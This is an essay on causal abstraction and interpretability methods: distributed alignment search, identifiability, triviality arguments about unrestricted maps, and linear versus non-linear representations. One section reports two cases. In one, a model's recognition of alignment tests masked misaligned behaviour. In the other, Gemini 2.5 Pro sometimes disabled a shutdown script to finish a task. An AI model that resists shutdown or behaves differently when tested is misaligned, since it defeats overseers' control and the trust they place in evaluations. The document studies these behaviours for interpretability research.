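Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search, the method that the 2023 paper introduced, learns one. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where".

The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions each variable may occupy. In a layer of 16 neurons, the researcher might assign the first four rotated coordinates to B1 and the next four to B2. The other eight are for activity unrelated to either variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls this remainder a causally irrelevant subspace.

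Next comes the swap. The network processes a base and a source, and a rotation matrix R converts the chosen layer's activations in both runs to the new coordinates. To intervene on B1, the researcher replaces the base's first four coordinates with the source's, leaves the other 12 alone, rotates everything back and lets the remaining layers finish:

new activations = R⁻¹(Rh_base with the coordinates for B1 taken from Rh_source).

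Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B), whose pairs both match, and the source is (C, D, E, E), whose first pair differs. Swapping B1 in the algorithm changes its answer from "yes" to "no", so the network should now answer "no" too. The loss measures how far the network is from doing this. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, so a probability of 0.2 for "no" produces a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the loss over many bases and sources. The network's weights stay fixed, so the search can change only how researchers divide up its activations.

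Finally, the researcher computes the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's) / (all swaps tested).

If the score is 1 across every possible swap, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. Networks trained on complex tasks are unlikely to reach this score, so in practice researchers use it to measure how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

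### What the search found

The 2023 experiments used a network with three hidden layers that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly, even for objects it had not seen. In a first layer of 16 neurons, the search found a rotation with an accuracy of 1.00 for the algorithm that computes both equalities. With only one dimension per variable, the best accuracy was 0.88. The closest alignment to whole neurons scored 0.73, and a separate search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. Without a rotation, the experiment would have suggested that the network did not implement the algorithm.

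Accuracy was good only in the first layer. In the third it was close to 0.5, about what an ineffective swap would achieve. An alternative algorithm, in which the network only stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the computation for later, also scored about 0.5 in every layer. The researchers then tried to split the representation of "the first two are equal" into parts that stood for the individual objects, by learning a second rotation inside the first. This also failed, which is good evidence that the first layer had already computed the relation rather than just storing the objects for later comparison.

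These scores come from the data used to fit the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts. They are better evidence that a suitable rotation exists than that it would work on new inputs.

A second experiment shows why the splitting test matters. Geiger and colleagues used a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. In a negated sentence the direction reverses. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. In layer 9, using 256 dimensions for each variable, the search again reached an accuracy of 1.00. But the entailment variable could be split into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The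 network seemed to represent the two words separately, even though swapping both parts together had the same effect as swapping the relation between the words. A perfect score for a variable therefore doesn't establish what the variable represents.

The researchers also applied the method to untrained networks with random weights, which solved the equality task no better than chance. If the search could impose the algorithm on these networks, its successes elsewhere would be weak evidence that a network implements the algorithm. The search failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose as the hidden layer grew to many times the size of the 16-dimensional input. Geiger and colleagues took the control results as a sign that the method cannot create wholly new behaviour from random structure, but the rise also makes high accuracy weaker evidence when the layer is very wide.

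Later work extended the method to larger models. In the original search, researchers have to try different numbers of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it to swap. The paper applied Boundless DAS to the language model Alpaca.

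These results bear on two complaints in the 1990 argument, about separate effects and about what similar networks have in common. In the trained equality network, the two relations share neurons but have separate effects. Two networks with different weights can implement the same equality algorithm, though each needs its own rotation, and knowing this lets us predict the effects of intervening on either. However, the evidence concerns activations rather than knowledge stored in the weights, and the equality network had learned only one task.

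### What makes a state a representation

A variable can have a definite causal role without representing anything. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions under which a set of activations represents a property of the input. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a full definition.

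In one of her examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model represents parts of speech and can get them wrong.

Harding proposes a test for each condition. Probing tests whether the activations carry information about a property. To test whether the network uses that information, an experimenter reduces it, leaves everything else as it was, and sees whether performance gets worse. To test for misrepresentation in a particular case, the experimenter pushes the activations towards the correct value and sees whether performance improves.

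It is hard to remove one property from a model's representations without changing others. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". Suppose an edit that removes information about whether the nouns are singular or plural makes the model indifferent between the two verbs. The real cause could be that the edit also disrupted the model's analysis of which noun is the subject. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same results after the edit as before. She also requires the edit to reduce the information available to every plausible probe for the target property, because nobody knows how the later layers extract that information. She says that deciding which probes are plausible is an open problem.

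In the hand-built equality network, h1 and h2 together meet all three conditions. Their values show exactly whether the first two inputs are equal, and the output depends on them. The first swap was also a case of misrepresentation. The base input contained two equal pairs, but the experimenter set h1 and h2 to the state that stands for "different", and the network gave the wrong answer.

After a rotation, it is harder to say what carries the representation. In the two-unit network whose activations had to be rotated by 20 degrees, the first input is 1 whenever the activations lie on a certain slanted line. Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that the vehicle of a representation could be a set of points, such as this line, rather than any neuron or group of neurons.

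### Why misrepresentation is a problem

An experimenter can always force a network into the wrong state, but researchers usually want to explain errors that a network makes without interference. Geiger and colleagues identify a difficulty their own account has with such errors.

Suppose a network compares ordered pairs drawn from ten shapes, 100 pairs in all, and treats a pentagon followed by a hexagon as if they were identical. It seems natural to explain its wrong answers by saying that it misrepresents these two shapes as the same. The original algorithm correctly describes the network's internal state for 99 of the 100 pairs. But a second algorithm, which replaces B1 with a variable that equals 1 if the shapes are the same *or* are a pentagon followed by a hexagon, correctly describes it for all 100. Strictly speaking, the network implements the second algorithm. On that description,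 its internal state is correct even for the pentagon and the hexagon, so no internal mistake explains the wrong answer.

We therefore need a reason to prefer the less exact abstraction before we can say that a network misrepresents something. Harding's test relies on a standard for good and bad outputs, and by that standard the answer about the pentagon and the hexagon is wrong. But the test doesn't settle whether the state was supposed to represent "same" or the odd disjunction, because the experimenter chooses the property before running the test.

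One reason to prefer the original algorithm would be that the larger system tends to correct the answer as an error, so that the simple algorithm is an ideal towards which the network moves. Another is that simpler algorithms may be better guides to what a system will do next. Geiger and colleagues emphasize prediction most. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating causal variables in language models helped to predict how the models would handle variants of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Turkish lira.

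The same reasoning applies to a child who has learned hierarchical equality with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she compares the relations in general, she should also succeed when the faces are replaced with arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that her internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain, even though every test with shapes and faces had suggested otherwise.

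## The view that causal claims hold only relative to a set of tests

Geiger and colleagues would narrow their account of what the child represented only after she failed with the arrows, whereas Joshi and colleagues would rather state such limits from the start. They think a claim about a network's internals should name the quantity the researcher wants to know (the estimand), the interventions that bear on it (the intervention class) and the rival explanations that fit the evidence equally well (the equivalence class). They borrow these terms from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect.

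Proponents of this view might restate the claim "this direction causes refusal" as "On these 500 prompts, replacing the activation along this direction with its average lowers the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, and we have not ruled out that other directions in the same layer would lower it as much." Another team could check this version and would know what result would contradict it.

### Three levels of causal question

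Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. He argues that information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues' three questions about a model's refusals correspond to these levels.

Association means that p(y | h) differs from p(y). Refusal can then be decoded from the layer, but the layer need not compute it. Suppose an earlier layer recognises requests about weapons and sends this information separately to the direction in layer 12 and to the parts of the network that produce the refusal. The direction then predicts these refusals perfectly, but overwriting it would not change them.

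At the level of intervention, the researcher compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h′)), the refusal rate under the tested conditions after setting h to a chosen value. Both rates are averages, so they can be equal even when the intervention changes the model's response to many prompts. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, and still refuses 50 after an experimenter ablates the direction. The direction made no difference to any prompt if the model refuses the same 50 as before, but it made a difference to all 100 if the model now refuses the other 50.

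A counterfactual question concerns what the model would have done with one prompt, x₀, if h had been h′, written y(h←h′)(x₀). In medicine, experiments cannot answer such questions directly because, as Pearl says, we cannot take patients who received a drug and see how they would have fared without it. With a network, we can rerun all 100 prompts with the direction ablated and see which ones the model refuses. Pearl also points out that a causal model written as equations determines the truth of every counterfactual about its variables, and a trained network is such a model. If the network picks its words at random, the experimenter also has to reuse the same random numbers.

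Counterfactuals about a network's activations are easier to check than Joshi and colleagues suggest in their general warning, provided the researcher specifies what else would have changed along with the activation in question. Suppose a network computes h1 = x, h2 = x and output = h1 + h2. With x = 2, the output is 4. If we overwrite h1 with 5, the output becomes 7. If h1 had instead been 5 because the input was different, h2 would also have been 5 and the output would have been 10.

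*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) takes the second approach, changing the input and letting the unchanged network process it. Its reason is that intervening on single neurons reveals only their links to downstream neurons, which reproduces the network's architecture. Neither approach is wrong, but they answer different questions. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching gives the same result as a counterfactual in their sense.

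### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues use the levels to compare what researchers typically say about three popular methods with what the methods can establish. Researchers often describe the units of a sparse autoencoder as the model's own concepts. But training the autoencoder involves no intervention on the model, so the evidence is associational. It shows that the units describe the activations economically, though this may be one of many such descriptions.

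Researchers also use language models to describe such units automatically. The language model reads passages that activate a unit and proposes a label, such as "legal language", and the researchers test whether the label predicts the unit's activity on new text. Passing this test doesn't show that the unit affects the output, and another label, such as "long, formal sentences", might have predicted its activity equally well.

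Researchers search for circuits by intervening on the model. If ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour on the tested prompts, they have measured a real effect of that ablation. They usually conclude that this is *the* circuit for the behaviour, which implies that the circuit is necessary and that no other set of components would work as well, but neither claim follows from the average effect.

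In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use without meaning to make a causal claim. The study is therefore better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings.

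### What the evidence can single out

Evidence from the right level may still fit several explanations. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and the researcher's assumptions allow only one value for it. An explanation is identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence and assumptions determine which class it belongs to but not which member of the class it is.

Suppose an autoencoder describes recordings by two numbers, the loudness of speech, s, and the loudness of music, m. A second autoencoder uses s + m and s − m instead. If a recording has s = 3 and m = 1, the first encodes it as (3, 1) and the second as (4, 2). We can still recover the original values from the second code, since (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Both autoencoders reconstruct every recording perfectly, so we cannot use reconstruction error to decide whether the first number should mean "speech" or "total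 loudness".

Preferring sparse codes sometimes lets us choose between the two. For a recording of speech alone at loudness 3, the first code is (3, 0) and the second is (3, 3), so the first is sparser. But if every recording contained speech and music at the same loudness, the codes for a typical recording might be (2, 2) and (4, 0), and we would choose the second. Sparsity therefore leads us to the concepts we want only if the data vary in the right way.

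How much ambiguity matters depends on the researcher's goal. A classifier that separates harmful from harmless text with a flat boundary works equally well in either kind of code, because a linear change of coordinates keeps the boundary flat. Steering may require only the right subspace for a group of related concepts. Joshi and colleagues think that editing one item of knowledge and nothing else requires a coordinate for that item alone.

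Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. Sparse autoencoders divide the same activations into coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's choices, and researchers usually regard this as a problem. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study cells and organs without asking which level is the real one, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different research contexts. Tests can still show which decomposition is better for a particular purpose. If we turn down only the music, one number changes in the first code for recordings and two change in the second, so the first is more useful to someone who wants to control the music separately.

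### Recovering concepts from activations

Causal representation learning studies when researchers can recover the variables that produced a dataset, except for their order and scale. It generally assumes that these are variables people can understand, such as a review's topic and sentiment, and that an unknown function turned them into the data. Recovering them is impossible in general without further assumptions. The extra information may come from interventions on the variables, natural variation across settings, or restrictions on the function, such as sparsity.

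Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in one or more concepts. The researcher doesn't have to know which concepts changed, or how many. If the changes are diverse enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that varied, up to order and scale.

The guarantee does not ensure that the method can separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. Suppose one text in every pair praises a restaurant and the other complains about a film. If we write each shift as (sentiment, topic) and count each change as 1, every pair shows the shift (1, 1), and the method can recover only a mixture of the two. Adding pairs that praise and criticise the same restaurant gives the shift (1, 0), and subtracting this from (1, 1) leaves the effect of topic alone, (0, 1).

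A researcher could notice this problem by looking at the texts, before experimenting on the network. It is harder to check whether the theorem's other assumptions hold for a particular language model. A recovered concept, like one that a probe finds, may also play no part in producing the output.

### True but narrow claims

On the interventionist definition, A causes B if some intervention on A would change B in some circumstances. This condition is fairly easy to meet, so Woodward, who helped develop the definition, distinguishes causal relationships by their stability, proportionality and specificity, all of which come in degrees.

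Stability is the extent to which a relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. Suppose ablating a direction cuts the refusal rate from 90% to 40% for English prompts but has no effect for Welsh ones. The Welsh result doesn't change the fact that the direction drives refusal in English. A combination of causes can also have a more stable effect than any of its members. In a distributed network, each neuron's effect might vary across contexts while a direction that combines many neurons keeps the same effect.

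A cause is proportional to its effect if its description includes everything that matters to the effect and no irrelevant detail. If a model refuses whenever the activation along a direction is above 4, then "it refused because the activation was 7.3" is too detailed, and "because the activation was above 2" is too vague. "Because the activation was above 4" is proportional. In the example of the pecking bird, "red" was a better description of the cause than "crimson" for the same reason.

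Specificity has two senses. In one, a specific cause gives fine control over its effect, like a dial rather than a switch. Biologists say that a single protein that triggers the development of an entire body part merely permits the process and does not instruct it. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) examines Woodward's suggestion that this sense of specificity explains the distinction. A direction that can only turn refusal on or off may be similar, and we would learn little from it about how the model composes a refusal. In the other sense, a specific cause has only one effect. If ablating a direction stops refusals but also worsens the model's grammar, the direction is less specific in this sense.

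*Causal selection in context* (2025) describes a reply to the worry that these standards reflect only what researchers happen to care about. On this reply, properties such as stability and specificity are general ways in which causal relationships differ, so they can justify emphasising some causes over others. The stability of a direction's effects does not depend on how much stability researchers decide they need. More specificity is not always better for someone who wants to change an outcome. For example, the fact that smoking causes many diseases is a good reason to discourage it.

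Woodward's distinctions soften two of the 1990 argument's demands, that representations be stable and that they be separable from one another. Both are matters of degree, and a representation that falls short of the ideal can still be a cause. But this makes calling a representation a cause less informative, since almost any neuron with a route to the output could qualify. It is generally more informative to describe how far the effect extends and what else changes with it.

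### Whether success on a task is enough

Some think interpretability researchers should worry less about these questions and more about whether their methods work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective and stand in for goals that researchers cannot yet test directly, such as detecting deception in future models.

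The post's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that behaved perfectly on the company's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests, so researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. This result was useful even if other directions would also have worked.

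*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes a causal finding that involved no internal state. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

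Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. The DeepMind post gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", which could score well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Until someone tests the detector on lies without admissions, "it detects lies" and "it detects admissions" are in the same equivalence class. The post recommends testing on different data for much the same reason, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether researchers can use theory to determine in advance which tests they need.

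So far the evidence for that is thin. The DeepMind team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but experiments largely showed that they did not. Joshi and colleagues say that identifiability makes this failure predictable, but they offered the explanation after the results were known, and they acknowledge that they have not yet validated their framework by predicting failures in advance. The proxy tasks have a better record of correcting mistaken expectations, while identifiability theory offers a reason why a method that passed one test might fail the next.

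### Whether relative claims describe real causes

A causal claim that comes with a list of tests is still a claim about the network, not just a report of an experiment. "We ablated this direction and refusals fell" reports an experiment, but the network's weights make "Refusals would fall if anyone ablated this direction on these prompts" true or false even if nobody runs the experiment. The second claim is relative to an intervention only in the way that a drug's benefit is relative to a comparison. A drug can work better than a placebo and worse than a rival drug, and both are facts about the drug.

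Joshi and colleagues compare interpretability to studying two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. The example supports the view that what we can discover depends on our tests, but not the stronger view that there is nothing to discover without them, because the filing was magnetised before anyone tested it.

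Joshi and colleagues come closer to the stronger view when they discuss the philosophy behind their position. They treat representations that behave identically under every available interaction as equivalent "for our purposes", and remain neutral about what else might be true of them. This is a sensible rule for what to assert now. But if two such representations later behaved differently under a new intervention, we would say that they had been different all along, as we do with the filings.

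On the weaker reading, researchers may assert whatever follows from all the remaining explanations. For example, if every explanation implies that replacing a layer's activations would reverse an answer, they can say that it would. But if the explanations involve different attention heads, they cannot yet say which head was responsible, although further tests might show which one was.

Causal claims about single outputs also hold on this view, because they don't require a stable representation. But they are about what an activation does rather than what it represents. If a model stops lying when an experimenter subtracts a "deception" direction, the model may represent deception along that direction, or it may have lost something else it needs in order to lie.

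## How much freedom the mapping from network to algorithm may have

To say that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers must decide which network states represent which values of the algorithm's variables. If any mapping is allowed, they can find any algorithm almost anywhere. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used such "triviality arguments" against simple theories of computation, according to which a physical system performs a computation if we can match its successive states to those of the computation.

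Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun has four slightly different temperatures over four seconds. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the other two B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, like the machine. Other labels would match it to other machines, so the rock would be performing countless computations at once.

Chalmers replied in 1996 that the system must also divide into parts that correspond to the components of the computation, with matching causal relations among them. The rock fails because the labels cover only the temperatures it happened to have, not what it would have done if it had started in state B. Causal abstraction similarly requires that each variable have its own counterpart in the network and that the two agree under intervention. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*,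 proved that these requirements exclude very little if the map can take any form. Geiger and colleagues regard the result as a stronger version of the old triviality argument.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

An alignment map gives each layer's activations new coordinates. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, some such map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, so the two agree after every interchange intervention. The map has to be one-to-one and treat each layer separately, but it can otherwise be arbitrarily complex.

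One assumption is that we could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of inputs that can be any real number. Another assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random starting weights has this property with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

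The theorem also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some setting of its activations that would lead to that output. A language model with a large vocabulary might in theory violate this assumption by being unable to make some words its top choice, but this seems rare in practice. The network must be big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one extra neuron in every layer. It must also already solve the task.

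This last assumption limits the claim that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. A network that adds can't be mapped to an algorithm that multiplies, because their outputs would differ even without an intervention. The theorem covers only different ways of computing the same answers, but researchers who ask *how* a network solves a task want to tell those apart.

### Why a free enough map always succeeds

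Suppose a network has three possible inputs, a, b and c, and each puts a layer of two neurons in a different state. An unrestricted map can give these states any codes we choose, such as (1, 1) for a, (2, 2) for b and (3, 3) for c. Either coordinate then identifies the input, so we can recover any variable of any algorithm from the first coordinate by looking up the value the variable would have for that input.

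Now suppose we run the network on a and swap in the first coordinate from b. The result is (2, 1), a code that belongs to no input, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. We choose unused activations from which the later layers produce whichever answer, "yes" or "no", the algorithm predicts after this swap. The second coordinate still records that the base was a, so every combination of base and source has its own code, and we can make a separate choice for each.

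The proof extends this idea to an infinite list of inputs and works through the network one layer at a time. There are always enough codes and activations, because even an infinite list has fewer entries than a line has points.

This construction does not depend on how the network solves the task, because the map already contains the algorithm's answer for every swap and uses the later layers only to output it. Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to an extreme form of overfitting.

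### What trained maps achieved

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it by training, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best ones to swap. The linear map is essentially the rotation used in distributed alignment search. It suits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces, such as lines and planes. The non-linear map is a small neural network whose output can always be converted back to the original activations. Adding or widening layers makes it more powerful.

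They first returned to hierarchical equality, using a trained network like the one Geiger, Wu and colleagues had studied in 2023. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the accuracy of the algorithm that computes both equalities again dropped sharply in the third layer. With a ten-layer non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The earlier finding that the network holds the two relations in its first layer but not its third therefore depended partly on the use of linear maps.

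On a network with random, untrained weights, the most powerful maps still reached more than 80% accuracy, although guessing would give about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task. The map can still succeed because the score measures accuracy after a swap, when the map determines which activations the later layers receive. It can learn to supply ones that produce the right answer. Without an intervention, the map only converts the activations to new coordinates and back, so it can't correct the network's mistakes.

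The second set of experiments tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other person's name.

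With a non-linear map, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size, even though only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task when trained. Alignment with the two smaller models was worse after full training, possibly because their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the necessary information harder to extract.

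Sutter and colleagues also tracked the largest model during training. The model began to master the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had almost perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance.

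### Whether such maps can be learned and reused

One algorithm in the equality task, which only stores the first object, stayed at around 50% with all three kinds of map, even though further tests suggested that the network's layers still contained that object's identity. Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. A likely reason is that swapping an object requires a new comparison with the second object, whereas swapping an equality changes only a yes-or-no value. Geiger and colleagues stress that these interventions were hard to learn even for researchers who knew they existed. That difficulty offers limited reassurance, since a more powerful map might succeed.

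The Pythia maps' failure on new names is more telling. The maps worked on sentences held out from training, so they hadn't merely memorised examples. But their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences. A map that had found a variable the model uses to track who gave what to whom should work for any name the model can handle. Testing on held-out examples of the same kind, as most experiments do, would not have revealed the problem.

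Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation anyway. They illustrate what this commits them to with a circuit for hierarchical equality that has two internal units. One unit, D1, is 1 if the first two objects match. The other, D2, computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, and the output copies it. No unit holds the relation between the last two objects. But suppose we define

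B1 = D1, and B2 = 1 if D1 = D2, otherwise 0.

B2 is then 1 exactly when the last two objects match. The usual algorithm is therefore an abstraction of this circuit. To change B1 without changing B2, an experimenter has to flip both D1 and D2, which directly overwrites the final answer.

Many people would deny that this circuit ever compares the second pair. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation, and that the circuit does implement the algorithm because the map passes every interventionist test. We could exclude such maps as unnatural, or require an independent theory of what the states represent, but either requirement would go beyond interventionism. They also see a benefit in the theorem, since its proof shows how to control a network in the terms of any suitable algorithm, though the method is often impractical.

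This reply saves the definition, but if a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, we learn almost nothing from the claim alone that it implements a particular one. Geiger and colleagues agree that a good explanation must also help predict how a system will handle new inputs or respond to further training. A map will help with this if it follows encodings the system uses, because the system will encode new inputs the same way. Their main evidence that maps can help with prediction comes from experiments by Huang and colleagues, which used only linear maps.

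### Restricting the map or charging for complexity

Researchers could limit in advance which maps they allow, but this leads to what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly, while allowing every map makes a successful mapping uninformative. Researchers have no principle for choosing a limit between these extremes.

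Some restrictions are tighter than linearity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a representation using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. Suppose a property changes the activations by only 0.01. An ordinary linear map could multiply that change by 100 to produce a full-sized variable, but these maps could not. Restricting the map blocks the theorem but does not guarantee a correct result. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can fit spurious features.

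Another approach is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. They proposed controlling for how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and measuring how compactly one could describe it. Sutter and colleagues think none of these proposals settled the argument. If a rotation scores 90% and an eight-layer map scores 100%, researchers still have to decide whether the gain of ten percentage points justifies the more complex map.

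The Pythia results at least suggest a way to disqualify some maps by testing the same kind of map on the model before and after training. The eight-layer map scores almost 100% either way, so its score reflects the map itself. The linear map's score rises as the model trains, so it probably reflects something the model learned. Sutter and colleagues find this reasoning appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

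### Whether linearity is more than a convenience

Linear encodings are likely because the next layer can easily use them. Each neuron in that layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can recover a variable stored along a direction in one step. Neuroscientists use a similar argument when they look for information that a downstream brain area could easily extract. But linear encoding isn't necessary, because networks also apply non-linear functions, and several layers together can use information that no single weighted sum would reveal.

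Training may favour linear encodings in some networks more than others. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) analyses mathematically how such representations develop, and finds that the outcome can be close to that of a purely linear network with a particular smooth activation function, but can be very different with ReLU. If this holds, whether linearity is a good assumption depends partly on the network's design.

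Some small networks clearly encode information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. The symbol A might contribute 1 along A's direction in first place and 0.1 in second place. The sequence A, A then gives 1.1 along that direction, and replacing this value changes both positions at once. No choice of linear subspaces gives each position its own variable.

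Evidence from large language models is easy to misread because a linear map can capture a curved encoding. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the days are evenly spaced. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only about 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days. Moving the activations gradually along that line therefore takes them through states the model doesn't normally use. But the circle lies in a plane, which a linear map can pick out. Replacing both of Monday's coordinates in that plane with Thursday's changes the day exactly.

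Recent work on steering mostly concerns the limits of moving activations in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how a language model's activations encode the mean of a distribution it is predicting from. For means between 300 and 700, the activations lie along a curve. Moving them in a straight line pushed the model's predictions well outside the intended distribution, while following the curve kept them much closer to it. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports that the degree of linearity varies across steered concepts. These results are evidence against treating every concept as a single direction that can be strengthened or weakened, but they don't show that swapping a whole subspace would fail.

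In their 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode relevant information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that has a non-linear representation, though they accept that some linear features need several dimensions. These claims can both be right, because some of the evidence for non-linear encoding concerns curves inside a linear subspace, or information that a probe can read but the model may not use. For language models, linear maps with several dimensions per variable are a reasonable default, but this default is based on experience and new experiments could change it.

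### Freedom within a variable and between variables

Whether a map mixes variables may matter more than whether it is linear. One model might store an object's position as distances east and north of a landmark, and another as a distance and a compass bearing. The conversion between them is non-linear, but "move the object to this spot" means the same in both. Researchers call a representation block-identifiable if the evidence singles out each group of coordinates, such as the group for position, but not the individual coordinates inside it.

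*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) identifies which coordinate changes preserve an abstraction in which each concept has its own block. Any reversible change within a block is safe, even a non-linear one. So is reordering the coordinates, provided that researchers track which ones belong to which concept. The paper proves that this is the largest class of changes that is always safe, because any change outside it breaks at least one abstraction built on the same blocks, though it may leave others intact.

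Their counterexample uses two binary variables, x1 and x2, each its own block. We replace them with y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they are the same, and y2, which equals x2. This loses no information, but setting x1 to 0 now means copying the current value of y2 into y1 instead of writing in a fixed number. Recovering x1 also requires both new variables. The circuit with D1 and D2 has the same problem, since the value D2 must take when we set B1 depends on the current value of B2.

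By this standard, linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mapping to be safe. Cubing a variable is non-linear but safe, while a rotation is linear but unsafe if it mixes two variables that were previously separate.

Zaghw and colleagues also tried transferring interventions between models. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others on artificial data, each with two blocks of two coordinates. Only the reference model and four of the others reconstructed the data accurately enough to be kept. The researchers edited a block in the reference model to give a concept a new value, translated the edit into the other models' coordinates and compared the decoded results with the correct ones. The normalised error was at most 0.012, not much more than the models' error of roughly 0.008 when reconstructing unedited data. The setting was favourable because the autoencoders' structure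 matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used known concept values to identify the blocks.

The theorem also assumes the blocks and an exact abstraction, which limits how far it can resolve the triviality problem. If we started from B1 and B2, we would say that D1 and D2 mix the variables, and vice versa. Zaghw and colleagues show which changes preserve a division into variables once we have one, but they leave open how to find the right division in a trained network.

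## Whether a successful intervention shows how the network normally works

When a swap changes a network's answer as an algorithm predicts, the experimenter has found a way to control the network. Even with only linear maps, this does not show that the network follows the algorithm when nobody intervenes, which is what researchers usually want to conclude. The swap may have activated a connection that ordinary inputs never use, joined two unrelated directions, or put the network in a state it would never enter by itself.

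### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how swapping the activation along a single direction can produce the predicted answer even though the network does not use that direction. The swap works only if the activation along the direction differs between the base and source runs and changing it can affect the output. This illusion arises when one part of the direction differs between the two runs and another, unrelated part affects the output.

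Suppose an input x feeds three hidden units:

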